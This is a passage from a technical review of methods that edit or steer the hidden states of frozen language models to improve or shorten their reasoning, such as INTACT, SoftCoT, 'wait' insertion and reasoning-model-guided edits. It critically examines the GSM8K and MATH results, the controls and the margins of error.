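| True-or-false logic | 58% | 84% | 100% | 54% | 3 |
| Movie recommendation | 63% | 53% | 86% | 56% | 13 |

Llama got every true-or-false logic question right while writing three tokens on average. Mehrafarin and Konstas interpret the short answers as a sign that the model writes steps only when a task needs them. An edit that pushes the model straight to "True" or "False" would also produce short answers.

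One way to test whether the edit improves the reasoning or only controls the answer would be to choose a wrong option for each question, label the states by whether they lead to that option, and build the direction as before. If the model then chose the wrong option about 85% of the time, the edit would be controlling the answer. Rotating the state to the failed average left Llama with 7% accuracy on the true-or-false logic task, where guessing gives about 50%, which suggests the edit may control the answer. But answers with no "True" or "False" in them also count as wrong, so it isn't clear how often the edit made the model choose the wrong one.

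The comparison with the CoT prompt is also uneven. The CoT score comes from one attempt per question, while the edit comes from about 185 scored attempts at each Llama question. At least one of those attempts was right on 96% of the questions, so copying a state already known to work would have scored about that much. The averages and the rotation therefore lose some of what the search found. The 19-token count also excludes the search, during which the model has to write the full chain and then generate an answer after each patch.

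GSM8K is better evidence that the edit affects more than the final answer, because the model can't easily guess the right number and, with the edit, it writes a short calculation. In one problem, Ali has 21 dollars and Leila gives him half of her 100. Llama answers 121 with the direct prompt, but with the edit it writes that it should add 21 and 50, and gets 71. Overall, it reaches 86% accuracy with 39 tokens using the edit, compared with 85% with 179 tokens using the CoT prompt.

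For most GSM8K questions, there is a state from which the frozen model can write a correct and much shorter solution. The model may not have done all the reasoning in those 39 tokens, because the states used to recover the answer come from a chain in which it had already worked on the problem. In the Ali example, it never writes down that half of 100 is 50. It may have calculated this while writing the short solution, or the averaged states may have already contained the 50. Building the direction only from tokens before the chain's first calculation would help distinguish between these explanations.

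### What is lost in the average

If the directions contained a general way of solving a kind of problem, averaging them over a task should preserve it. Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged each task's directions and tested the average on the same questions it came from, which should be easier than testing it on new ones. Llama stayed at 46%, and Qwen dropped from 52% to 50%.

This is what would happen if the directions mostly encoded answers. On a yes-or-no task, directions towards yes and directions towards no would largely cancel, and their average would push the model towards the same answer on every question. On the six tasks with two answers, Llama scored between 45% and 65% with the average direction.

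The average direction raised Llama's mean score from 17% to 40% on the three tasks with numerical answers, but lowered it from about 50% to 47% on the other 22. A state can be labeled recovering on a yes-or-no question just because it makes the model say the right word, whereas on GSM8K it usually has to get the model to write out some of the calculation. Averaging the GSM8K states would also cancel out the particular answers, but it would preserve the tendency to calculate. Object counting fits this explanation less well, since the direction barely changed Llama's score there, although the CoT prompt nearly doubled it.

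The lack of gain from averaging therefore applies to the mean over 25 tasks and to this way of building a direction, not to every shared edit. He and colleagues strengthened the same feature for every question, which brought Llama close to its CoT accuracy on GSM8K. They found that feature by comparing CoT prompts with direct prompts, which differ in whether the model writes steps. Recovering and failed states instead differ in whether the answer is right, and what makes an answer right varies by question.

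The average directions usually lowered accuracy on tasks other than their own. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied each of Qwen's directions to the other 24 tasks, accuracy was lower than with the direct prompt in 465 of 600 combinations.

### Finding the direction for a new question

Using question-specific directions in practice requires finding them without the answer key. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained a regressor to predict the direction from the direct prompt alone, but using the predicted directions left accuracy at the level of the direct prompt. They suggest that their collection of questions and directions could be used to train a better regressor, and that might work, at least for arithmetic. But if a direction contains the answer, predicting it requires solving the problem before writing any steps, which the language model already fails to do.

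Another approach would be to let the model write its chain and then guess which states are recovering. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained linear probes to do this and tested them on held-out questions. Given one recovering and one failed state from the same task, the probes scored the recovering one higher on average 84% of the time for Llama and 80% for Qwen. A probe trained on one task also did better than chance on nearly all the others.

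These figures may overstate how well a probe could choose a state within a single chain. The two states in a comparison usually come from different questions, and easy questions have more recovering states than hard ones. A probe that only recognized easy questions would therefore score well, but it wouldn't help choose between states from the same question. Mehrafarin and Konstas checked that the probes weren't relying only on a token's position in the chain, but didn't run the same check for question difficulty.

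They also don't report using the probes to choose states for an edit. In a similar test, Yuan and colleagues used a probe to pick the best of 12 whole solutions from Qwen2.5-7B. Its picks were correct 70% of the time, slightly below the 72% from picking at random.

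## Inserting sixteen learned vectors after the question

Mehrafarin and Konstas could not predict a useful direction from the prompt alone. Tire, Tejaswi and colleagues (2026), in *INTACT*, had more success with a different training target. They trained an encoder, a network that turns the frozen model's hidden states for a question into 16 vectors. They insert these vectors after the question, and the model processes them like extra tokens before writing its solution as ordinary text.

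Inserting the vectors after the question changes no existing hidden state, because the question's tokens come earlier and can't attend to them, so strictly speaking it isn't an edit. But the model is frozen, and the answer tokens attend to the 16 new positions much as they would to an edited entry in the cache. In Llama-3.2-3B, the new positions add 448 hidden states (16 in each of 28 layers), which happens to be the most that Huang and colleagues edit in LLaMA-2-7B.

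### From 60 positions to 76

The encoder builds the vectors in four blocks of four. Suppose the question has 60 tokens. The frozen model processes them, and the encoder turns the 60 final-layer states into the first four vectors. With these appended, the model has 64 positions, and the encoder uses all 64 states to produce the second block. Two more rounds complete the sequence:

$$60 \to 64 \to 68 \to 72 \to 76$$

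The model then writes its answer from all 76 positions, and the encoder plays no further part. In symbols, block $j$ is

$$v_j = f_j\big(H([x, v_1, \ldots, v_{j-1}])\big)$$

where $x$ is the question, $H$ gives the frozen model's final-layer states, and $f_j$ is the encoder. Each block therefore depends on how the model has processed the blocks before it.

The encoder is a six-layer transformer with 107 million parameters, about 3% as many as the 3-billion-parameter model. It has roughly 100 times as many parameters as Huang and colleagues' edit, so it can learn much more new content from the training data.

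### Replacing written steps, then rewarding answers

For the mathematics experiments, Tire and colleagues used 322,712 problems from GSM8K-Aug, an enlarged GSM8K training set with solutions written as short calculations. The solution to the problem about Beth's cookies has three steps: 4 × 2 = 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 6 each. In the first training stage, the frozen model processes the question followed by the first written step, and separately the question followed by the first block of vectors. Both times, it predicts the rest of the solution, and the training program adjusts the encoder to bring the two sets of predictions closer together.

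Next, two blocks replace two steps, and so on up to four, always with at least one step left in writing. If $z$ stands for the written steps, $v$ for the blocks and $u$ for the rest of the solution, the loss after replacing $i$ steps is

$$\frac{1}{|u|}\sum_t \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:i}, u_{<t})\,\big\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, v_{1:i}, u_{<t})\big)$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two predictions for a token are identical. In the cookie problem, the next step starts with 8, so a block that contains the result of the first step would lower the loss. But the written steps also give the model a style of solution to continue, and a block could lower the loss by conveying only that style.

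A second term in the loss keeps the model close to its normal behavior. The model writes a solution after the vectors, and this term penalizes any difference between its predictions for that text and the ones it would make without the vectors. Tire and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-3B reached 78.8% accuracy on GSM8K with the term and 42.9% without it.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes eight solutions to a problem, and each gets a reward $r$ of 1 if its answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The program then computes

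$$A = \frac{r - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. If four of the eight are correct, those four get about +1 and the others about −1, and the program changes the encoder to make the higher-scoring solutions more likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, nothing changes. Tire and colleagues therefore kept only problems that the model, with the vectors from the first stage, solved on some attempts but not others. This stage mostly makes the model more reliable on problems it can already solve.

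### Results on GSM8K

Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 79.3%, averaged over three encoders trained with different seeds. The 3.5-point gain is just above the margin of error of about 3.2 points for two independent runs. On three other sets of word problems, which weren't in the training data, average accuracy rose from 66.5% to 68.8%.

The model also wrote fewer tokens per GSM8K problem, 195 instead of 261. The average time per problem fell by 19%, from 4.18 to 3.39 seconds. The new time includes the 0.13 seconds needed to build the vectors.

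The next table shows GSM8K accuracy, in percent, when the model has to stop after a given number of tokens.

| Token limit | No vectors | After Stage 1 | After Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 15.3 | 15.2 | 24.7 |
| 256 | 61.6 | 65.0 | 72.2 |
| 384 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 78.4 |
| 768 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 79.3 |

After Stage 1, which trains the vectors to replace up to four written steps, the model still seems to write out most of the solution. It writes 225 tokens on average and solves no more problems within 128 tokens than it does without the vectors. If the vectors replaced those steps, the model should reach the answer much sooner. Stage 2 shortens the answers by another 30 tokens and accounts for the whole gain at the 128-token limit, although its reward depends only on whether the answer is correct.

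### One encoder for twelve tests

Tire and colleagues trained another encoder for the same model on 12,000 examples, of which 64% were mathematics, 21% science and 14% code. They tested it on four mathematics, five science and three commonsense benchmarks. As a control, they used the same two training stages to train a constant prefix, meaning 16 vectors that are the same for every question. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

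| Tests | No vectors | Encoder, Stage 1 | Encoder, Stage 2 | Constant prefix, Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 68.8 | 70.4 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
| Science | 57.4 | 69.1 | 73.6 | 64.6 |
| Commonsense | 42.6 | 49.3 | 61.6 | 48.5 |

Accuracy on three commonsense benchmarks rose by an average of 19 points without any commonsense training data. It rose from 32.4% to 56.2% on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, from 42.9% to 64.3% on SocialIQA, and from 52.6% to 64.2% on ECQA, a version of CommonsenseQA.

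These gains are far too large to be chance, but they probably don't mean that the model learned common sense. All three tests are multiple choice, and the encoder had already been trained on that format in Stage 2, which rewarded it for correct option letters on science questions.

Without the vectors, the model also scored unusually low on HellaSwag and ARC-Challenge. Meta's model card, reproduced by NVIDIA, lists 69.8% and 78.6% for this model. With Tire and colleagues' prompt, which had no worked examples and did not use the model's chat format, it scored 32.4% and 50.1%. Adding the vectors raised its scores to 56.2% and 72.6%, still below the published ones. The setups differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the vectors recovered an ability the model had not shown with the prompt alone. On GSM8K, the model's score without the vectors was already close to the published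 one (75.4% against 77.7%), and adding them raised it by only 3.3 points.

Unreadable answers explain little of this, since the scoring program could extract an option from 99.2% of the HellaSwag answers generated without the vectors. Those answers rambled, though, averaging 776 tokens for questions with four options. With the vectors, answers averaged 60 tokens, including the 16 inserted positions.

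### What the constant prefix leaves open

On mathematics, the constant prefix did almost exactly as well as the encoder. A fixed set of vectors can't contain information about a particular problem, so it must work more like an instruction, perhaps to write in a certain style and then stop. Nearly all of the mathematics gain in this experiment therefore didn't require information about the question. Tire and colleagues did not repeat the constant-prefix test for the encoder trained only on mathematics, which produced the 79.3% on GSM8K.

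The encoder's lead of 13 points on commonsense and 9 on science is harder to interpret. Tire and colleagues argue that adapting the vectors to the question helps on these tests. But the benefit may come only from adapting to the kind of question, since the encoder could produce one set of vectors for word problems and another for multiple choice. The constant prefix has to serve both, and three-quarters of the Stage 2 training questions were mathematics. Training a separate constant prefix for each kind of question would test this explanation.

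The constant prefix is also a fairly weak version of a question-independent change, because it has only about 49,000 trainable numbers and enters the model only at the input layer. *ReasonCACHE* (Gupta, Isola and colleagues, 2026) trained constant keys and values for every layer of a frozen model. On GSM8K, LLaMA-2 scored 44.8 points higher with these than with the best prompt of worked examples, while constant vectors at the input layer gave only modest gains. Those prefixes could be as long as 1,024 positions, so the results aren't directly comparable with those for the 16-position prefix here, but they show that a constant change can do more than this control suggests.

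### Vectors from the wrong question

Tire and colleagues also tested whether the vectors have to match the question. They used Llama-3.1-8B and an encoder trained on mathematics, after Stage 1 only.

| Vectors inserted | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | Accuracy on three other sets | Tokens on three other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 754 | 53.9% | 745 |
| Made for this question | 84.4% | 269 | 72.1% | 207 |
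| Same vectors, blocks shuffled | 77.0% | 438 | 67.3% | 401 |
| Made for another question | 70.9% | 513 | 64.5% | 480 |

On GSM8K, replacing a question's vectors with another question's removed the whole gain. Tire and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't act as a generic prompt. But on the other three datasets, the wrong vectors still produced 10.6 points of the 18.2-point gain. Some of their effect is generic, because this model rarely stops writing after it reaches an answer without vectors, and even the wrong ones shorten its output.

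The 13.5-point drop on GSM8K shows that the vectors contain something about the question and that the model uses it, but not how much the right vectors help. For example, if the vectors repeat the numbers in the problem, the right numbers would add little because the model can already see them in the question, while numbers from another problem could easily mislead it. This would fit with the constant prefix doing so well on mathematics, though that result comes from a smaller model with different training data.

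Shuffling the blocks also lowered accuracy, so their order matters. They may represent successive steps, but they also always appeared in the same order during training. To test whether each block needs to build on the previous ones, Tire and colleagues retrained the encoder to produce all four from the question alone. Accuracy on GSM8K was 82.4%, only 2 points lower and within the margin of error, but answers grew from 269 to 767 tokens. Building the blocks in sequence therefore shortened answers much more than it improved accuracy.

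Tire and colleagues did not decode their vectors to see what they contain. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) decoded the vectors from two methods, Coconut and CODI, that fine-tune the whole model to reason in vectors. On arithmetic problems that the models answered correctly, it recovered a known correct series of steps in up to 65–93% of cases, depending on the model. On two logic tests, the models almost always gave the same answer without the vectors. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) also found that disturbing Coconut's vectors had little effect, and concluded that they serve mainly as placeholders. Training a model to produce vectors in place of written steps therefore doesn't guarantee that it uses them for reasoning.

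### SoftCoT, the earlier method

*SoftCoT* (Xu, Guo et al., 2025) had already inserted question-specific vectors into a frozen model. A smaller frozen model processes the question followed by several placeholder tokens. A trained linear layer converts the smaller model's final states at those placeholders into vectors that the larger model can use. The larger model then writes a chain of thought as usual. Unlike INTACT, SoftCoT produces all the vectors at once, without using the larger model's hidden states.

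On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 79.6% with a CoT prompt and 81.0% with SoftCoT, averaged over five runs. Untrained placeholders gave 80.0%, and a 24-token hint written by the smaller model gave 80.8%, so there is little sign that the learned vectors improved the arithmetic. Llama's gain on StrategyQA was larger, from 65.6% to 69.0%, but the test has only 458 questions and the margin of error is about 6 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 49.7% to 60.6% on StrategyQA. It started at the level of guessing, so the vectors may again have made up for a prompt that didn't work.

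Tire and colleagues trained SoftCoT themselves and compared it with INTACT on Llama-3.1-8B. INTACT scored 82.3% on GSM8K and SoftCoT 81.0%, a difference that could be chance. INTACT used 192 tokens per problem and SoftCoT 250, counting the inserted vectors.

SoftCoT has also done worse than written steps. In *Latent Thoughts Tuning*, Liu, Min and Cheng (2026) tested both on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B and measured 36.8% with SoftCoT and 49.5% with a written chain of thought. With the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 26.9% and 29.5%. They had first fine-tuned the models on GSM8K solutions, so the result is weaker evidence of how SoftCoT performs on a model that already reasons well when asked, without this fine-tuning.

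## Edits made at chosen moments during generation

Edits can also help partway through an answer, for example when the model should check a result or try another approach. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often do this without edits because their developers trained them to write long chains of thought. Three studies try to bring out similar behavior in base models, which have had no such training, by editing their hidden states at chosen moments. One study chooses the moment with a simple rule about the text, another with a classifier that reads the model's hidden states, and the third with a reasoning model.

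### After a sentence full of numbers

Besides attention, each layer of a transformer has an MLP, a small network that processes every position separately. It computes thousands of intermediate numbers and combines them into an update to the hidden state. *Activation Control for Efficiently Eliciting Long Chain-of-thought Ability of Language Models* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) amplifies 150 of the roughly half a million such numbers in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

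To find which numbers to edit, they collected two answers to each of 160 problems from the MATH training set. A Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 wrote a long, correct answer with phrases like "let me double check", and an ordinary instruction-tuned model wrote a short, wrong answer without such phrases. They ran both answers through the model they wanted to edit and kept the numbers that differed most between the two. More than half of the numbers with a large difference were in the last layer.

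The trigger is a sentence with at least five digits. The program starts the next sentence with "wait", then holds off from inserting the word again for four sentences. After each "wait", it changes every selected number $A$ to

$$A' = A\,\big(1 + 4f(t)\big), \qquad f(t) = 0.17 - 0.033\,\log(t - 0.997)$$

where $t$ is the number of tokens since "wait". The curve imitates how these numbers naturally rise and fall after that word in Qwen2.5-7B. If the logarithm is natural, the first token gets a factor of 2.4, the second 1.7, the tenth 1.4 and the hundredth 1.1. The edit could therefore touch a large part of the answer, and Zhao and colleagues don't report how large.

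The table gives accuracy on MATH500 in percent, including versions with only part of the method.

| Condition | Qwen2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 30.8 | 69.2 | 68.0 |
| "Wait" only | 30.0 | 66.0 | 64.0 |
| Constant amplification only | 28.6 | 69.2 | 64.2 |
| "Wait" and constant amplification | 29.2 | 66.4 | 62.6 |
| "Wait" and fading amplification | 31.2 | 72.0 | 76.0 |

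The 8-point gain for Qwen2.5-Math-7B exceeds its margin of error of about 5.5 points. The study's other gains are all within their margins of error, including a rise from 18 to 23 correct answers out of 40 for Qwen2.5-7B on AMC23. But across seven models and three tests, accuracy rose in 16 of 17 comparisons and stayed level in the other. The edit probably helps a little, unless Zhao and colleagues tuned its settings on these tests.

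It is less clear why the method helps. Inserting "wait" alone made all three models in the table slightly worse. It raised the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with signs of self-reflection from 10% to 48%, but "wait" itself counts as a sign, so inserting the word guarantees an increase. The full method reached 49%. The fading curve seems to make the difference, but an earlier test in the same paper, with slightly different settings, found that constant amplification with "wait" did improve accuracy. Applying the same curve to 150 randomly chosen numbers would show whether the selection matters.

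In the printed example, the model must find how many divisors 196 has. The unedited model correctly factors it into $2^2 \times 7^2$, notes that both exponents are 2, and stops without an answer. The edited model adds "Wait, I see the mistake here", repeats the factorization, and works out $3 \times 3 = 9$. The earlier work contained no mistake, so the edit helped by making the model continue.

### When a classifier sees no reasoning

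Wang, Ma and Xu (2026), in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization*, use the model's own states as the trigger. They had Mistral-7B answer GSM8K training questions in several ways, and GPT-4o sorted the answers into those with reasoning steps and those without. They then trained a small classifier for each layer to tell the two kinds apart from a single hidden state. (For the commonsense and logic tests, they built a second set of answers in the same way.)

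The classifiers check every position in the prompt and the answer, in the half of the layers where they work best. If a classifier gives a state less than a 50% chance of coming from an answer with steps, the program edits that state. It has no fixed vector to add, so it searches for a new state each time:

$$h^* = \arg\max_h \left[\log f(h) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert h - h_0\rVert^2\right]$$

Here $h_0$ is the original state and $f(h)$ is the classifier's probability. The first term pulls the state towards reasoning, and the second keeps it close to $h_0$. The program follows the gradient in small steps, with some random noise, until $f$ passes 0.9 or it has taken 200 steps.

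The second term is very weak in practice. With the published settings ($\lambda = 0.01$ and a step size of 0.1), each step undoes only about a thousandth of the distance the state has already moved. In Wang and colleagues' measurements, the state moved almost equally far for every $\lambda$ between 0 and 0.1, although accuracy was best near 0.01. Stopping at 0.9 probably limits the edit more than this term does.

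The next table shows accuracy before and after the edit, in percent.

| Model | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 11.3 → 18.2 | 52.7 → 57.3 | 56.1 → 57.2 | 50.6 → 52.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 21.6 → 28.8 | 53.3 → 59.7 | 52.9 → 54.8 | 42.8 → 44.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 49.3 → 51.3 | 54.3 → 57.3 | 71.7 → 73.5 | 53.4 → 59.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 5.7 → 6.7 | 11.7 → 15.0 | 27.9 → 29.8 | 37.5 → 39.7 |

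Mistral and Gemma each gained about 7 points on GSM8K, well above the margin of error of about 3 points. The other two models gained too little to rule out chance. On StrategyQA, three of the models did little or no better than guessing, with or without the edit.

The edit seems to work mostly by getting the model to write steps. When the prompt was only the question followed by "Answer:", the edit lengthened Mistral's average answer to a GSM8K problem from 16 tokens to 68. In one problem, Christina needs 0.75 gift bags for each of 16 guests, at 2 dollars a bag. The unedited model answers 12 dollars, which is the number of bags. With the edit, it writes $16 \times 0.75 = 12$ and then $12 \times 2 = 24$. But most edited answers still contained few steps. GPT-4o rated their reasoning at 0.25 on average, on a scale from 0 for a bare answer to 1 for a full chain of thought. Wang and colleagues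 did not test the obvious alternative, a CoT prompt. The search takes about 0.33 seconds, compared with 0.04 seconds to generate a token normally.

Wang and colleagues' method beat five simpler edits, including fixed steering vectors, in 28 of 32 combinations of model and test, often by only a point or two. They did not tune the strength of the fixed vectors for this comparison. The SVAMP scores for the unedited models and for their method all match a whole number of correct answers out of 300, but none of the 20 SVAMP scores for the simpler edits does. Those 20 scores may be averages over several runs or come from different questions.

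### When a reasoning model disagrees

The strongest results come from using two models. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025), a base model generates the answer while a reasoning model processes the same text and is used to determine when to edit the base model's hidden states.

The method first sorts the reasoning model's sentences into categories. Venhoff and colleagues averaged the model's hidden states over each of 430,122 sentences and trained a small sparse autoencoder on the averages. For one 7-billion-parameter model, this gave 15 categories, with labels such as "Performing Calculation Steps" and "Listing Given Data".

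They then trained one vector per category for the base model. During training, the base model reads solutions by the reasoning model to about 9,800 questions. Wherever its own top prediction differs from the next token in the solution, training adjusts the edit to make the solution's token more likely. The edit at position $p$ is

$$\alpha(h_p, c)\,V_c$$

where $V_c$ is the vector for category $c$, and $\alpha$ is a strength that a small network computes from the base model's state $h_p$.

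When the base model answers a new question, the program edits the base model's hidden state at positions where it and the reasoning model predict different next tokens. The reasoning model's state at that position determines which category of vector the program adds. For example, if that state indicates a calculation step, the program adds the calculation vector to the base model's state at one layer.

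Venhoff and colleagues measure how much of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models the edits close. On GSM8K, the edits raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 71.5% to 90.7%. The reasoning model scored 93.4%, so the edits closed $19.2/21.9$, or 88%, of the gap. The table gives the GSM8K results for all nine pairs of models. The Open-Reasoner-Zero models come from reinforcement learning on the base model, while the R1-Distill models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1's solutions. QwQ had both kinds of training.

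| Base model | Reasoning model | Unedited | Edited | Reasoning model's score | Gap recovered | Tokens edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 25.0 | 43.2 | 47.0 | 83% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 51.9 | 68.1 | 74.7 | 71% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 71.5 | 90.7 | 93.4 | 88% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% | 12% |
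| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill | 74.0 | 73.5 | 90.8 | −3% | 16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill | 45.6 | 44.0 | 94.3 | −3% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | R1-Distill | 77.3 | 81.7 | 97.2 | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% | 29% |

Across GSM8K, MATH500 and another 1,000 problems from MATH, the edits closed an average of 76% of the gap to the Open-Reasoner-Zero models but only about 8% of the gap to the R1-Distill models. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while imitation also teaches it new ones. They acknowledge that their vectors may be worse at capturing what the R1-Distill models learned by imitation.

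This claim is narrower than the one in the 2025 version of the paper, in which edits guided by R1-Distill raised Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K score from 37.8% to 63.4%, closing 56% of the gap. With the revised method and prompts, the same pair of models shows no gain.

The controls used the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter Open-Reasoner-Zero pairs, where the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500. Choosing a category at random lowered this to 20–28%. Replacing the learned vectors with random ones of the same length made both base models worse than no edit did. Applying the learned vectors at random positions recovered 28% of the gap for the larger model and made the smaller one slightly worse. The gain therefore depends on the vectors, the categories and the timing.

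### What the reasoning model contributes

The same few vectors are used for every question, so the base model has to supply each problem's numbers itself. The results are therefore good evidence that it can carry out many of the individual steps. They don't show whether it could have produced the whole solution on its own, because the reasoning model is present throughout.

Disagreement between the reasoning model and the base model helps time the edits. If the base model is about to write a wrong total, a reasoning model that has processed the solution so far will often predict a different number, so the edit comes just before the mistake. The choice of category also helps, since predicting that a calculation comes next requires some information about where the solution is heading. The random-category control kept the timing and recovered about a quarter of the gap, so most of the gain depends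 on combining the right category with the right timing, both of which the reasoning model supplies.

A more independent test would be to train a classifier on the base model's own states to choose the moments and categories, then remove the reasoning model. If most of the gain remained, the base model would already contain much of the information about when to use each category. For now, the method is a way to study training rather than a way to get answers with less compute, because the reasoning model has to process the whole text and scores higher alone in nearly every test.

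Part of the gap also comes from the prompt. Base models received only a short instruction to answer the question, while the reasoning models also had an instruction to reason step by step. Venhoff and colleagues did this on purpose, so that any reasoning would come from the edits. But Qwen2.5-32B then scored 69.5% on GSM8K, below the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, which suggests that the prompt was holding it back. In the 2025 version of the paper, it scored 92.6% without edits. The scoring may have changed as well, but much of the 26-point gain could be a recovery of what the model can do with a better setup. (Scores for base models vary a lot in general. Qwen2.5-1.5B gets 39.1% on MATH500 here and 15.6% in Zhao and colleagues' tests, both without edits.)

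Some edits may also just help the model finish its answer. For the smallest model, 32% of the edits on GSM8K were in the category "Answer Declarations", meaning sentences that state the final result. A base model that keeps generating text until the token limit would score higher with these edits even if its reasoning didn't improve.

One printed solution shows how hard it can be to tell reasoning from recall. The problem asks for the largest possible value of $|a|+|b|+|c|$ if $ax^2+bx+c$ stays between −1 and 1 for all $x$ from 0 to 1. With edits at about 12% of its tokens, Qwen2.5-32B first gets 1, then writes that this seems too low. The first values it tries are 8, −8 and 1, which give the correct answer, 17. This looks like self-correction, but nothing in the text explains where those values came from, and the model may have memorized them.

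### A signal the base model does not act on

Backtracking, in which a model abandons its current approach and tries another, is a distinctive behavior of reasoning models. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for its origins in Llama-3.1-8B and the R1-Distill model made from it.

They had GPT-4o mark where the reasoning model backtracked in its solutions. They then ran the solutions through both models and averaged each model's layer 10 hidden states from between 13 and 8 tokens before the marked points. Subtracting the overall average from this gave one vector per model. The two vectors were similar, with a cosine of 0.74.

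Adding the base model's vector to the reasoning model's hidden states during generation made the reasoning model use "wait" and "hmm" much more often. The reasoning model's own vector had about the same effect. Neither vector made the base model backtrack.

So the base model's states contain a signal that tends to come before backtracking, but the signal does not make the model backtrack. This is almost the reverse of the idea that base models can reason but lack the information about when to do it. Here, some of that information is already present, and training seems to have made the model backtrack in response to it. This finding also fits Venhoff and colleagues' failure to improve the same base model with help from the same reasoning model.

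The base model's vector does not directly make "wait" more likely, so its effect isn't just a push towards particular words. But Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm" and did not measure accuracy, and a base model might change course without using either word. Random noise also made the reasoning model write "wait" more often, though the vector had a much larger effect. The signal often appeared without backtracking and was sometimes absent when backtracking happened, so it can be only part of the mechanism. They studied one pair of models, and the reasoning model had learned by imitation. An Open-Reasoner-Zero model would be a useful next test because, under Venhoff and colleagues' explanation, its base model should already have more of the necessary behavior.

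### Fewer checks in a model that already reasons

Edits at chosen moments can also make a reasoning model check its work less. *VERS* adds one direction at every paragraph break in the chain of thought after the first 256 tokens, whether or not the model is about to check its work.

The method computes the direction with two networks, one that describes a hidden state in words and one that turns a description back into a state. It starts with the hidden states at 35 points in a single solution, each where Qwen3-1.7B was about to start a paragraph with a word like "Wait" or "But". It edits the description of each state, replacing the predicted doubt with a prediction that the solution continues. It then turns the original and edited descriptions back into states, subtracts one from the other, and averages the differences over the 35 points to get the direction.

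On the full GSM8K test, the edit cut the number of generated tokens by 45.8%, while accuracy fell by 0.8 points from 90.3%. Random directions of the same length, tested on an easier subset, did not shorten answers. Accuracy fell more on harder problems. On MATH500, the edit cut tokens by 31.3% and accuracy fell by 3.1 points. On 128 competition problems, it cut tokens by 14.1% and accuracy fell by 7.0 points from 50.0%.

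In contrast to the base Llama model, a model that already has the habit of checking its work will often start checking after one edit at one position. Another experiment in the same study edited Qwen3-1.7B at paragraph breaks where it had gone straight on with its solution. A single edit towards doubt raised the share of next paragraphs that began with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same length did not raise it.

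Recognizing which checks are worth making is harder. A probe on the hidden states could partly do this. Given two paragraph breaks, only one of which came before a check that corrected a wrong answer, the probe ranked that one higher 84% of the time. But two attempts to make the edit selective did not improve the balance between accuracy and length.

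## How the gains depend on the model and on the number of worked examples

An edit that more than doubles one model's GSM8K score can leave another model's unchanged. The table compares CRFT, BREP and INTACT, which each have results on at least four models. Each CRFT score is the highest among twelve variants. The last column gives the gain as a share of the problems the unedited model got wrong.

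| Method | Model | Unedited | Edited | Gain | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRFT | LLaMA-2-7B | 14.6 | 32.8 | 18.2 | 21% |
| CRFT | LLaMA-2-13B | 30.9 | 40.3 | 9.4 | 14% |
| CRFT | Mistral-7B | 38.4 | 48.2 | 9.8 | 16% |
| CRFT | LLaMA-3-8B | 64.5 | 71.0 | 6.5 | 18% |
| BREP | Llama 3 8B | 80.0 | 82.8 | 2.8 | 14% |
| BREP | Llama 3.1 8B | 87.3 | 91.6 | 4.3 | 34% |
| BREP | Qwen3-8B | 95.1 | 95.3 | 0.2 | 4% |
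| BREP | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 95.4 | 96.9 | 1.5 | 33% |
| BREP | Qwen3-14B | 96.5 | 96.8 | 0.3 | 9% |
| INTACT | Llama 3.2 1B | 44.0 | 48.7 | 4.7 | 8% |
| INTACT | Llama 3.1 8B | 72.3 | 83.6 | 11.3 | 41% |
| INTACT | Llama 3.2 3B | 75.8 | 79.3 | 3.5 | 14% |
| INTACT | Qwen2.5-3B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 2.1 | 9% |

The gain in points mostly shrinks as the unedited score rises, partly because models that make fewer errors have less room to improve. Qwen3-8B gets only about 65 of the 1,319 problems wrong, and up to 26 of those could be faulty, based on Cobbe and colleagues' estimate of errors in the dataset. Its gain of 0.2 points is about three problems. The share of errors removed has no such trend, with strong models at both the top and the bottom of the range.

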